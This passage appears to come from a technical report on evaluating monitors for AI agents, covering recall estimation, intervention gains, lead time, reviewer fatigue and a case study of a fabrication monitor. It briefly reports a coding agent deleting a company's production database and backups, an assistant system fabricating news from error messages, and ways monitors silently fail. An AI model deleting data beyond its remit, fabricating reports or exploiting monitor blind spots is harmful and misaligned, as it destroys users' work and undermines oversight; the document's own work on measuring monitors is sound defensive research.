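This approximation is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. For the audit, it gives an upper limit of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which would be 990 failures in 990,000 runs. The monitor caught 90, so its recall may be as low as 90 / (90 + 990), or 8%.

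The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the monitor may have missed nothing. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such upper bounds in later calculations to be cautious can backfire. An operator who set aside money for 990 unpaid refunds would be making that mistake.

If the reviewers do find failures, they can calculate an exact binomial interval for the failure rate. The upper end is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of finding that many failures or fewer, and the lower end is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of finding that many or more. Two failures in 3,000 runs give an interval from 0.008% to 0.24%, which corresponds to between 80 and about 2,400 missed failures and a recall between 4% and 53%.

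A much larger audit is necessary to show that recall is high. *SemReuse* (2026), a paper on database queries that use language models, gives the number of missed cases that a recall target allows:

$$\text{missed cases allowed} = \text{cases found} \times \frac{1 - \text{target}}{\text{target}}$$

With 90 failures found, the requirements are as follows:

| Recall to establish | Missed failures allowed | Unflagged runs to read, with no failure found |
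|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | about 32,000 |
| 80% | 22 | about 121,000 |
| 90% | 10 | about 236,000 |

These figures account for the largest audits covering a good part of the 990,000 runs. They are also the smallest audit sizes that could succeed. A monitor that had missed exactly ten failures would meet the 90% target, but an audit of 236,000 runs would probably find at least one of the ten, since the chance of finding none is only about 7%.

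All of this assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, allowed for reviewer mistakes when they planned their audit. To rule out a problem rate above 5%, a perfect reviewer would need about 59 clean transcripts, one who catches 80% of problems would need about 75, and one who catches half would need about 120. If reviewers in the audit of 3,000 runs caught only half of the failures, the upper bound on missed failures would double to 1,980, and the monitor's recall could be as low as 4%. This is a concern if reviewers see only the trace, because the failures a monitor doesn't flag are likely to be those that leave few signs there.

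### How many failures are needed to measure recall

Suppose an operator instead collects failures without using the monitor and checks how many of them it catches. If the true recall is about 90%, the usual approximation gives the number of failures needed for a 95% margin of $m$ as

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{m^2}$$

The last two columns show how many random runs somebody would have to check to find that many failures:

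| Margin | Failures needed | Runs to check if 1 in 100 fails | Runs to check if 1 in 10,000 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 3,500 | 350,000 |
| ±5 points | 139 | 13,900 | 1.4 million |
| ±3 points | 385 | 38,500 | 3.9 million |
| ±1 point | 3,458 | 345,800 | 35 million |

The first row is slightly optimistic, because the approximation is poor for small samples. If a monitor catches 36 of 40 failures, the exact interval runs from 76% to 97%.

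An operator needs fewer failures to show that recall is at least 90% if the monitor's true recall is much higher. Catching 29 out of 29 failures is enough, since a monitor with 90% recall would do so less than 5% of the time. If the monitor misses one, the operator needs 46 failures, and if it misses two, 61. A monitor with a true recall of 95% would catch all 29 only 23% of the time, so an operator who plans on 29 will often have to collect more.

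Planted failures can supply these numbers cheaply, but the result then applies to planted failures.

### Sampling where a second monitor is suspicious

Reviewers can find more of the missed failures by concentrating on runs that look suspicious for some other reason. They divide the runs into groups, sample each group at a different rate, and weight each run they read by the size of its group divided by the number of runs read from that group.

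Mohl and colleagues did this for monitors built from language models, which they call scanners. The scanners read transcripts of agents taking benchmark tests and looked for flaws in the tests, such as answers left where the agent could find them. For each benchmark, the researchers aimed to review 25 transcripts that the scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not, and then reweighted the results. These are the figures for scanners that used GPT-5.4:

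| Flaw | Confirmed cases that the scanner had flagged | Recall after reweighting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accessible to the agent | 52 of 62 (84%) | 70% (58–84%) |
| Unclear answer format | 14 of 20 (70%) | 25% (13–51%) |
| Answer easy to guess | 18 of 19 (95%) | 93% (80–100%) |
| Broken tools | 9 of 10 (90%) | 74% (42–100%) |

The answer-format scanner shows how much the weights can matter. It missed only six of the 20 confirmed cases, but reviewers had read a small share of the transcripts in the groups those six came from, so the six represented many more cases.

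The researchers wanted about 100 confirmed cases for each scanner but found between 10 and 62, which is why the intervals are wide. The reviewers could also see the scanner's output when they made their decisions. If that made them more likely to agree with it, the true recall is lower than the figures in the table.

Suppose a second monitor, using different evidence, marks 9,900 of the 990,000 unflagged runs as suspicious. Reviewers read 1,500 of these and 1,500 of the other 980,100. They find 15 failures in the first sample and none in the second. The estimate is 15 × 9,900/1,500 = 99 missed failures, which puts the first monitor's recall at about 48%. If that estimate is right, a plain random sample of 3,000 unflagged runs would probably have contained no failures.

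A poor second monitor makes the method inefficient but doesn't bias the estimate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which applies the method to judging a model's answers, points out that the estimate's validity comes from random sampling within each group and from the weights.

The design gives weak evidence about runs that neither monitor flags. Reviewers found no failures among 1,500 of these runs, but by the rule of three, the failure rate in this group could still be as high as 0.2%. That would mean about 1,960 missed failures and a recall of only 4%. Each reviewed run in this group also represents 653 runs, so finding a single failure there would have lowered the estimated recall from 48% to 11%. Mistaking one successful run for a failure would have had the same effect.

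*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains why nobody can remove this weakness entirely. The ideal design would sample only the defective cases, but the operator would already have to know which ones they are.

### Estimating the total from the overlap of two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document.

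Suppose the monitor finds 90 real failures and a second detector finds 60, of which 45 are also among the monitor's 90. The monitor therefore caught 45 of the second detector's 60, or 75%. If the detectors are independent, those 60 are a fair sample of all failures, so the monitor's recall is about 75% and the total is about 120:

$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{\text{found by A} \times \text{found by B}}{\text{found by both}} = \frac{90 \times 60}{45} = 120$$

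Together, the detectors found 105 different failures, so they missed about 15. The usual 95% interval for the total number of failures is roughly 108 to 132.

That interval accounts for chance, but not for failures that neither detector can catch. Suppose another 280 failures left no sign in anything either detector reads. The counts of 90, 60 and 45 would stay the same, as would the estimate of 120, but the true total would be 400 and the monitor's recall 22.5%. When two detectors tend to catch the same failures, the method underestimates the total and overestimates the recall of both.

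Unverified alarms have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If the second detector's list still contained 60 false alarms alongside its 60 real failures, the estimate would double to 240. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that when one list is complete and correct, the estimate is too high by a factor of one divided by the other list's precision. If the lists have no failures in common, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

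The most careful recent test of the method on AI agents concerns missing log entries rather than missed failures. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions in 300 runs and repeatedly shut down the software that delivers the logs, so that some actions did not reach any log. The test system kept a true count for comparison. Theodoro excluded 23 runs for technical faults, many apparently caused by the laptop going to sleep or running low on power.

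Two of the three records were ordinary logs, which lost entries in the same outages. The third was the final state of the environment, which misses an action only if a later one overwrites or undoes it. When the estimate used all three records, its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 remaining runs. When it used only the two logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions.

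Theodoro also simulated a case in which the logs lost more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. When the loss was one-fifth higher for those actions, the share of intervals that contained the true count fell to 19%. The intervals were hardly any wider than before, so an operator would have had no warning. Operators therefore have to judge whether two detectors are independent enough from how the detectors work, rather than from the estimate.

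Two LLM judges that read the same trace are like the two ordinary logs, because a misleading tool reply can fool both judges. Theodoro cites one attempt to estimate the number of labelling errors from the overlap between LLM judges. The estimate's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a count of the errors found.

For the online shop, it would be better to pair a judge with a program that compares promised refunds with the payment records. The two would miss failures for different reasons, but the program checks only refunds, so the overlap between the failures they catch could be used to estimate only the number of failed refunds.

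## Whether acting on an alarm improves the outcome

A monitor can detect most failures and still leave its operator worse off. Suppose software restarts every flagged run. If a run would have succeeded but the second attempt fails, the restart has turned a success into a failure. Recall, false-alarm rate and AUROC don't measure what happens after the alarm.

### The gain from a restart

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, calculate the effect of responding to an alarm with a simple clean restart. In a clean restart, the software abandons the flagged run, restores the starting conditions and lets the agent try again with the remaining budget. Let $q$ be the chance that the current run would succeed if left alone, and $p$ the chance that the fresh run would succeed.

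A share $(1-q) \times \text{recall}$ of all runs are failures that the monitor flags. Restarting them turns a share $p$ into successes. Another share, $q \times \text{false-alarm rate}$, would have succeeded but are flagged anyway, and restarting them loses the success whenever the fresh run fails, which has a chance of $1-p$. Runs without an alarm don't change, so the change in the success rate is

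$$\text{gain} = (1-q) \times \text{recall} \times p \;-\; q \times \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1-p)$$

Take a monitor with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, on runs that would succeed half the time. It classifies 90% of runs correctly whatever $p$ is, and the gain works out as $0.5p - 0.05$. In percentage points:

| Chance that a fresh run succeeds ($p$) | This monitor | Perfect monitor | Restarting every run |
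|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | +5 | −40 |
| 0.5 | +20 | +25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +35 | +40 | +30 |

The third column is the ceiling on the gain, $(1-q)p$. A perfect monitor flags every failure and nothing else, so its gain is the share of runs that fail, $1-q$, times the chance that a restart rescues one, $p$. If $p$ is zero, even a perfect monitor produces no extra successes, although stopping failing runs early still saves money.

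The last column shows the results of the content-blind rule for this decision, which is to restart every run. When $p$ is 0.8, that rule gains 30 points without a monitor. Restarting on the monitor's alarms gains 35, so the monitor adds only five points.

Counting a monitor's mistakes is misleading for a similar reason. The loss from a wrong decision is the difference between what the two actions would have achieved. Suppose two monitors each choose the wrong action in 10 of 100 runs. Where the first monitor is wrong, continuing would succeed 50% of the time and restarting 48%, so its 10 mistakes lose 0.2 successes on average. Where the second is wrong, continuing would succeed 90% of the time and restarting 10%, so its 10 mistakes lose 8.

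### A restart rule tested on 19 programming tasks

Jain and Vedam ran coding agents 194 times on 19 issues from SymPy, an open-source mathematics library. Hidden tests checked the code after every action, so the researchers knew at which model call each run first solved its task.

The first 70 runs covered seven tasks, with five attempts each by GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash and a limit of 30 calls per attempt. The researchers used the recorded solving times to calculate what would have happened if software had restarted every run still unsolved after 16 calls. Luna's success rate would have risen from 82.86% to 85.14%. DeepSeek's would have fallen from 68.57% to 26.29%, because it often needed more than 16 calls to solve a task.

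The gain for Luna comes from one failed run. Only six of its 35 runs were still unsolved at call 16. Five were on a task that Luna never solved, so restarting them achieved nothing. The sixth was on a task that Luna's other four attempts had solved within nine calls, so a fresh attempt had an estimated 4 in 5 chance of success. That run was one of five on one of seven tasks, so the estimated gain is 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5, or 2.29%.

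The rule's benefit did not appear again on 12 new tasks. Luna solved seven of them by call 15 in every attempt, so the rule never applied. On the five harder tasks, Luna succeeded once in 25 attempts, at call 23, and a restart at call 16 would have prevented that success. Over all 19 tasks, Luna scored 68.21% with the rule and 68.42% without it.

The researchers then asked whether the data supported restarting or continuing in any individual case. Using the first 130 runs, they compared the two actions for each task and model at six points in the run. In 103 of these comparisons, at least one run was still unsolved. They would certify an action only if the confidence intervals for the two success rates did not overlap after a correction for the number of comparisons, and they certified none.

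With five attempts per task and model, this result is weak evidence about which action is better. Under the same correction, showing that a success rate is below 10% would take 90 attempts without a success. The study tested a fixed limit on calls, on one code library, so it isn't evidence that learned monitors fail to help. It does show that a small gain can easily come from a single run, and that a restart rule tuned on one model can do great damage on another.

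Another experiment in the study shows that an intervention can remove a symptom without improving the outcome. Some agents got stuck producing invalid tool calls. Resetting the conversation while keeping the files reduced the share of runs that ended in this error from 90% to zero. But the agents solved none of 20 tasks with the reset, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 57%.

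### The same alarms with two responses

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model trained to monitor an agent by reading the task and the agent's recent steps. They paired its alarms with two kinds of restart. A cold restart kept nothing from the abandoned run. The other kind also began with an empty conversation, but the agent could inspect, apply or discard the code changes from the abandoned run.

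The agent, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 66.6% of its tasks without intervention. At a threshold meant to flag 25% of successful runs, the published rates imply the following for every 1,000 runs:

| | Cold restart | Restart with earlier changes |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 228 | 228 |
| Of these, rescued | 46 | 66 |
| Successes flagged | 160 | 160 |
| Of these, lost | 44 | 14 |
| Net change in successes | +2 | +52 |

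These totals match the measured success rates of 66.8% and 71.8%. Both columns used the same monitor, with the same recall and false-alarm rate. Compared with running the agent once without a monitor, the cold restart used 18% more tokens and the better restart used 44% more.

An operator who applied the gain formula to the cold restart with $p$ set to the agent's overall success rate, 66.6%, would expect a gain of almost 10 points instead of 0.2. The formula assumes that the fresh run's chance of success is unrelated to whether the first run was failing. That may hold for repeated attempts at one task, but flagged failures come mostly from hard tasks and false alarms mostly from easier ones. A cold restart succeeded on only 20% of the flagged failures and about 72% of the false alarms. Operators therefore have to estimate the gain task by task, as Jain and Vedam recommend, or measure these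 two success rates separately.

An operator who mainly wants to save money may do better with a stricter threshold and no restart. At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, stopping flagged runs saved 20.4% of the tokens but also cut off about three successful runs in every 100 runs.

### Interventions during a run

Software can also intervene without ending the run. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested two such interventions, triggered by a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94: undoing the agent's last action so it could try again, and adding a warning. On a set of questions that require several facts, undoing actions left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged at 70% but reduced MiniMax-M2.1's from 64% to 38%.

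Vasudev and colleagues account for such results with a more general version of the restart formula:

$$\text{gain} = \text{failure rate} \times \text{recovery rate} \;-\; \text{success rate} \times \text{disruption rate}$$

The recovery rate is the share of failing runs that the intervention turns into successes, and the disruption rate is the share of successful runs that it turns into failures. Both rates count runs whether or not the monitor flagged them, so they already reflect the monitor's recall and false alarms.

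The researchers recommend estimating these rates by running about 50 tasks with and without the intervention. In their pilot with Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent failed 89% of the time, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%. The formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. The pilot correctly predicted a gain, but its estimate of the disruption rate was rough because an agent with an 11% success rate succeeds on only five or six of 50 tasks.

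To test how much the monitor's choice of when to intervene mattered, the researchers also intervened at random steps, as often as the monitor did. Qwen3-8B answered 57% of the questions without intervention, 51% with the monitor's interventions and 49% with the random ones. Most of the harm therefore came from interrupting the agent at all. The same kind of comparison is needed when an intervention seems to help. In the *CURA* experiment, alarm-triggered help recovered 23 of 70 failures, but the experiment did not compare this with help given at random steps.

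Even a monitor that intervened only on runs that would otherwise fail would have added just 4 to 8 points on these questions. Running each task twice and always picking the better answer would have added 7 to 11 points. Neither gain is achievable in practice, because both assume perfect judgment about which runs will fail or which answer is better.

### Predicting what the response will achieve

Two runs can be equally likely to fail but need opposite responses. A stronger model may be able to rescue one, while the other can't be recovered and should stop. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by returning to the same point in a run and trying each option. Where the predicted failure risk was above 0.7, handing over to an expert was best at 46% of points and quitting at 48%.

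Better calibration can't solve this, because it changes each run's score but not the order of the runs, so a threshold still can't separate the runs worth rescuing from the hopeless ones. With everything else held fixed, training the monitor to predict the result of the handover instead of the risk of failure cut the average loss compared with the best available action from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1.

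The researchers then tried this on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model. A controller based on failure risk handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. The experiment doesn't show whether better handovers or better decisions to quit made the difference. The benefit was small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only help available was having the same model check its answer.

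### Lead time

An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough for the response to work. *Lead time* is the time between the alarm and the last moment when the response can still work.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) located the last point at which a simulated robot arm could still recover, by restoring saved states from failed attempts and trying again from each. For one robot policy, 34 of 66 failures contained a state from which either carrying on or a scripted recovery had at least an even chance of success. The last such state came at a median of step 64 out of 220. A monitor based on lack of progress caught 88% of the failures, but its alarms came at step 133 on average.

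Late alarms also reduce the savings from stopping a run early. In this study, stopping a failed attempt at step 133 saved the equivalent of about 0.09 robot resets, while a false alarm lost the equivalent of about 1.24. The monitor would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but its rate was 7.25%. Across several monitors and test sets, the usual measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 checks, but acting on the alarms did not clearly reduce losses compared with ignoring them in any of 15 comparisons.

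The costs are assumed, and every failure in the study was a timeout, so the exact figures won't apply to software agents. The result also depends on how often the robot fails. With a deliberately weakened policy, one monitor did reduce costs in three of six evaluations.

Agents' own forecasts may leave little time to act. *BAGEN* (2026) studied whether agents can tell that they will run out of budget. After using 60% of the budget, models still rated doomed runs as feasible more than 70% of the time.

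*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) has a good format for reporting lead time. It tests monitors that predict whether a language model's training run will fail, and lists four results side by side: failures caught, median lead time, compute saved, and compute lost by stopping healthy runs. Earlier warnings were less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol's AUROC was about 0.73 with a lead time of 2% of the run's budget, and 0.67 with a lead time of 10%.

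Some harmful actions leave no time to intervene once they begin. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single call to the hosting company did all the damage. A monitor that scores completed steps would have raised its alarm too late, so only a check before the call could have prevented the loss.

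A false alarm from such a check does less harm than an unnecessary restart, because the agent keeps its work and only waits for an answer. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a gate without exceptions can become unsafe when delay does more harm than the blocked action would.

### Reviewers with limited hours

If a person has to answer each alarm, the monitor's value depends on how many alarms that person can read carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and becomes less reliable with each further one. The requests came from 125 agent actions, many of them dangerous. When the monitor sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent all of them.

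Turan invented the fatigue curve, so the simulation can't show that real reviewers behave this way. Data from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that they do tire. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, which proves little alone because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic also inserted a dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic check caught 89%. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, and paid testers may be less careful than people working on their own systems.

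An operator should choose the alarm threshold and the review hours together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a limit on each reviewer's load. When alarms exceed that limit, the system slows down, pauses low-priority agents or brings in more reviewers, and it keeps human review for irreversible or high-impact actions.

### A rare and severe harm

Suppose the online shop's agent makes 1,000,000 runs a year, and ten of them would delete customer records, costing $100,000 each. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags nine of the ten and about 10,000 harmless runs. Each alarm pauses the agent while a reviewer spends five minutes checking it, which costs $5. Six of the nine real alarms come before the deletion, and the reviewer recognises three of those six as real.

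The reviews prevent 9 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 3 deletions, worth $300,000, and cost about $50,000. The shop gains $250,000 a year from a monitor whose alarms are false 99.9% of the time. The result changes a great deal with conditions outside the monitor:

| Change | Deletions prevented | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | +$250,000 |
| Reviewers have time for only half the alarms, picked at random | 1.5 | +$125,000 |
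| Tired reviewers recognise 5% of the deletions | 0.3 | −$20,000 |
| Every alarm comes after the deletion | 0 | −$50,000 |

Medical researchers make the same calculation when they decide whom to treat. They set a threshold based on how many unnecessary treatments they would accept for each necessary one. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), a threshold of 10% means accepting nine unnecessary treatments. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that acting on a test's positive results is better than treating nobody if the test's precision exceeds that threshold. A real alarm at the shop is worth $100,000 × 2/3 × 1/2, or about $33,000, so a $5 review pays for itself if precision is above 0.015%. The monitor's precision is 0.09%, which is high enough. For a lost $120 refund, with the same timing and reviewers, precision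 would have to be above 12.5%.

The shop couldn't confirm this by counting deletions, because a change from ten a year to seven could easily be chance, so it has to test the monitor and the reviewers separately. It can plant deletions to measure how many the monitor flags and how early. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing reviewers by slipping known bad requests into their queue and measuring how many they catch. The shop will still have only rough estimates of how many deletions to expect and what they cost, so it should repeat the calculation with less favourable values.

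### Reporting detection separately

Someone who builds monitors could object that none of this is a property of the monitor. Acting on Wang and colleagues' alarms added 0.2 points with one kind of restart and 5.2 with another, although the monitor was the same. A published figure for the monitor's value would also be useless to an operator who planned a different response.

This objection is a good reason to report detection separately. Recall and false-alarm rate are inputs to the gain formula, and an operator who responds to alarms in a new way can reuse them. AUROC is less useful because the formula needs the two rates at the threshold the operator will use. But reporting detection alone isn't enough, because a buyer who sees only an AUROC of 0.94 can't tell that acting on the alarms could lower an agent's performance by 26 points.

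Each kind of report supports a different decision:

| Report | What it is good for |
|---|---|
| Recall and false-alarm rate at a stated threshold, for each type of task | Choosing between monitors and estimating the effect of a new response |
| Lead time before the harm | Ruling out responses that would come too late |
| Results of the response on flagged failures and on false alarms | Choosing between responses |
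| Success, harm and cost with and without the intervention | Deciding whether to switch it on for a particular agent |

A monitor's vendor can measure the first of these on public benchmarks, but the buyer has to measure the last because it depends on the buyer's own agent, reviewers and costs.

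## Evidence from live operation and how it goes out of date

A buyer eventually has to run a monitor on live traffic to learn how it performs on the buyer's own agent. Offline tests use runs already collected and cleaned, and live data can differ from them in ways nobody thought to check.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a Toronto hospital that reads kidney ultrasound images and predicts which infants will need surgery for a blockage. The model reached an AUROC of 0.90 on images held back from its original collection. The researchers then ran it on new patients for five months without showing the doctors its predictions, and the AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. At the threshold they had set, the model flagged all 523 kidneys, of which 136 were obstructed.

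The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.84. After retraining, it was 0.92 on a further 711 kidneys. But at the chosen threshold, the model still flagged 48% of the healthy kidneys in this last group, compared with 31% in the original test.

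Live systems can also lack data that was available in offline tests. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running prediction models inside hospital records, tested 12 models silently and found AUROCs generally several points lower than offline. One likely reason is that some fields in the hospital's data warehouse were not available at prediction time. A monitor tuned on full transcripts would have the same problem at a company whose tracing software omits message text.

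### From offline tests to alarms with effect

An operator can introduce a monitor in stages, each of which risks a little more than the one before:

1. Test it offline on recorded runs and planted failures.
2. Run it in *shadow mode*, where it reads live traffic and records its alarms, but the alarms have no effect.
3. Let the alarms take effect for one team or one type of task.
4. Extend them to everything the agent does.

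*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway, the software through which all of the company's requests to AI models pass. The gateway always records usage, and administrators can turn on blocking separately, for the whole company or for one pilot group. New limits run in shadow mode until the administrators understand their effect.

In shadow mode, a flagged run continues to its end, so the operator can see whether it fails. In later stages, when alarms stop or restart runs, the operator can't learn which of those runs would have succeeded. The operator can keep some of this information by letting a small random share of low-risk flagged runs continue.

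Someone still has to determine which runs failed. If a new monitor in shadow mode flags 40 runs that the current one passes, it may have caught 40 more failures or raised 40 false alarms. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes filters for agents, treats such disagreements as cases to investigate, not as error rates. Shadow mode also can't show how reviewers will respond to the alarms. Hospitals have used silent trials for years, but according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, these trials still have no standard method.

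### A monitor that reads what the user reads

Wu's *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, published in October 2026, follows one monitor from offline tests to live alarms. The monitor watches the personal-assistant system that had turned error messages into plausible news. Wu owns and runs that system, and built the monitor and labelled the incidents with help from Anthropic's Claude, which also drafted the paper. No independent person checked the labels, so the paper is better evidence of how such a project can go wrong than of how well the monitor performs.

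Every morning the monitor reads the texts that the system has produced for its owner. Its first layer consists of five fixed rules, which look for:

- error codes or status messages in text meant for the user
- blogs or social media posts presented with phrases such as "research shows"
- exact phrases from fabrications that Wu had already documented
- claims that one thing "is essentially" another, without a label for the strength of the evidence
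- filler repeated three or more times, or headings with nothing under them

If a rule fires, the text goes to the second layer, an LLM judge, which has to quote the words it flags. Software then discards any quotation it can't find in the text. If no quotations remain, the verdict changes to "clean".

This arrangement costs nothing on days when no rule fires, but the judge never receives failures that the rules miss unless the operator turns on a setting that is off by default. Wu hopes that the judge will eventually recognise new kinds of fabrication, which it cannot do in normal operation.

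### Switching off each rule

Wu tested the rules on six fabrications from past incidents. For each one, a program confirmed that the monitor flagged the text, then disabled the rule thought to be responsible and ran the monitor again. If the monitor still flagged the text, that rule was not what had caught it. All six texts passed as clean once their rule was disabled.

This test guards against checks that only appear to work, like the 67 in the same system that had run empty code for months. It shows that a rule catches the case it was written for, but not that it will catch anything else. These are the offline results, with exact 95% intervals:

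| Texts | Flagged | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six known fabrications | 6 of 6 | not meaningful, because Wu wrote the rules from these incidents |
| Four legitimate texts | 0 of 4 | 0–60% |
| Four new kinds of fabrication | 0 of 4 | 0–60% |

One of the new fabrications was an invented conference acceptance. It contained no error code or known phrase, so its wording did not distinguish it from a true report. The offline test did not include the judge, and the judge's accuracy is unknown.

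An automatic test compares each label with the rule and fails if they differ. Wu argues that a wrong label would therefore be noticed. But the same two parties wrote the labels and the rules, so the test would pass if they misjudged a text in both.

### Criteria fixed in advance

People who have built a monitor usually want to see it in use, and they can find reasons to call almost any trial a success. Wu therefore wrote down three conditions for letting the alarms take effect before looking at the data from shadow mode:

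1. No recurring false alarm remains unfixed.
2. The monitor has made at least one confirmed catch, or has raised no alarms at all.
3. Days without alarms cost practically no model calls.

A second document specified which live days the analysis would count and how to classify an alarm, and it required Wu to report a quiet period as an absence of evidence. According to the paper's abstract, Wu froze these rules before the live period began, but the text gives the date as 31 July, five days after the first live day. Wu had not yet analysed the data, but real alarms would have paged someone, so Wu could already have known that the first days were quiet.

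On its first day, 29 June, shadow mode exposed a false alarm that the four legitimate texts in the offline test had not revealed. The rule against repeated filler flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared, and it would have done so every day. Wu changed the rule that day to ignore repeated text with little descriptive content. The monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm, and Wu switched it to live operation.

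The live period was supposed to last 14 days. One day didn't count because its record lacked a field that the rules required, and another was lost because the computer was off. On the remaining 12 days, the monitor raised no alarms.

A monitor that can't raise an alarm meets all three conditions, because it produces no false alarms, its trial period is clean, and it costs nothing. A fourth condition would close this serious gap by requiring that a planted fabrication, sent through the live system, trigger an alarm that reaches the person who is supposed to respond.

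### Why 12 quiet days give no precision figure

With no correct alarms and no false ones, the monitor's precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0}{0 + 0}$$

which is undefined. It might be tempting to report 100%, since no alarm was wrong. But then a monitor that somebody had switched off would also score 100%. Wu reports the precision as undefined, as the rules required.

Recall is also undefined, because nobody found a failure during those 12 days of the kind the monitor could have caught. The false-alarm rate is defined. If the days are independent, 12 days without a false alarm are compatible with false alarms on up to 22% of days, by the same calculation as for a clean audit. By 5 October the monitor had added 56 live records without an alarm. If each record stands for one day, the upper limit falls to about 4%.

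More quiet days will lower that limit, but they can't show whether the monitor would catch a fabrication. Fabrications may have become rarer, since the incidents that inspired the rules also led Wu to repair the system. Planting fabrications would test the monitor much sooner than waiting for real ones.

### The monitor's own silent failures

Wu also kept a log of the monitor's failures. It lists ten silent ones up to the end of the live period.

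In one case, the software showed the judge only the first 2,000 characters of a long text. The excerpt ended mid-word, and the judge reported that the text was truncated, although the original was complete. The software now marks where it has shortened a text and tells the judge about it. The rule about quotations alone might not have prevented this mistake, because the half-word at the end of the excerpt also occurs in the full text.

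The switch between shadow mode and live alarms was also broken, because its setting was in a file that the monitor's launch program never loaded. Nobody had noticed because the monitor was expected to run in shadow mode, which was the default. Wu found the fault by checking the switch before using it. Without that check, the monitor would have stayed in shadow mode for the whole live period, and the record would have shown the same 12 days without an alarm.

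A second fault further along the same path prevented alarms from lowering the system's daily quality score, as they were supposed to. The software added alarms to its list only after it had written the request for the score. Reports on the first live day incorrectly stated that the monitor's findings affected the score. A code audit caught the mistake that day.

The monitor's tests had also been writing invented failures into its live records about three times a day for roughly two months. Wu found this while collecting data for the decision to go live. An operator who skipped that step would have based the decision partly on test data.

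The monitor's ordinary operation exposed none of the ten. People found them by tracing data, auditing code or reading the monitor's reports sceptically. The first draft of the paper listed only eight, and comparing it with the record of code changes turned up two more, so there may be others. *When Errors Become Narratives*, the earlier study of the same system, had warned that an LLM judge is subject to the same failures as the system it judges, and Wu built this monitor knowing that.

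In later audits, Wu asked what each check in the system would report if the thing it checked had already failed. One program that verified an audit log returned "ok" even when someone had deleted the whole log. A scan for leaked passwords gave the same "no leaks" message when it could not run. Operators can test for this by deleting a copy of the log or stopping the scanner and confirming that the result changes. This test shows that an all-clear depends on the check having worked, just as disabling a rule shows that an alarm depends on the rule.

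### Changes that make a result expire

Even a thorough validation describes one agent, with its tools, users and records, at one time.

A new model can change what normal behaviour looks like, which is why Dubey's monitor fell to chance level on another model family. New models may also be harder to monitor in general. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests to track the properties that make it possible to monitor agents. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Recall measured on last year's model may therefore overstate a monitor's recall on this year's.

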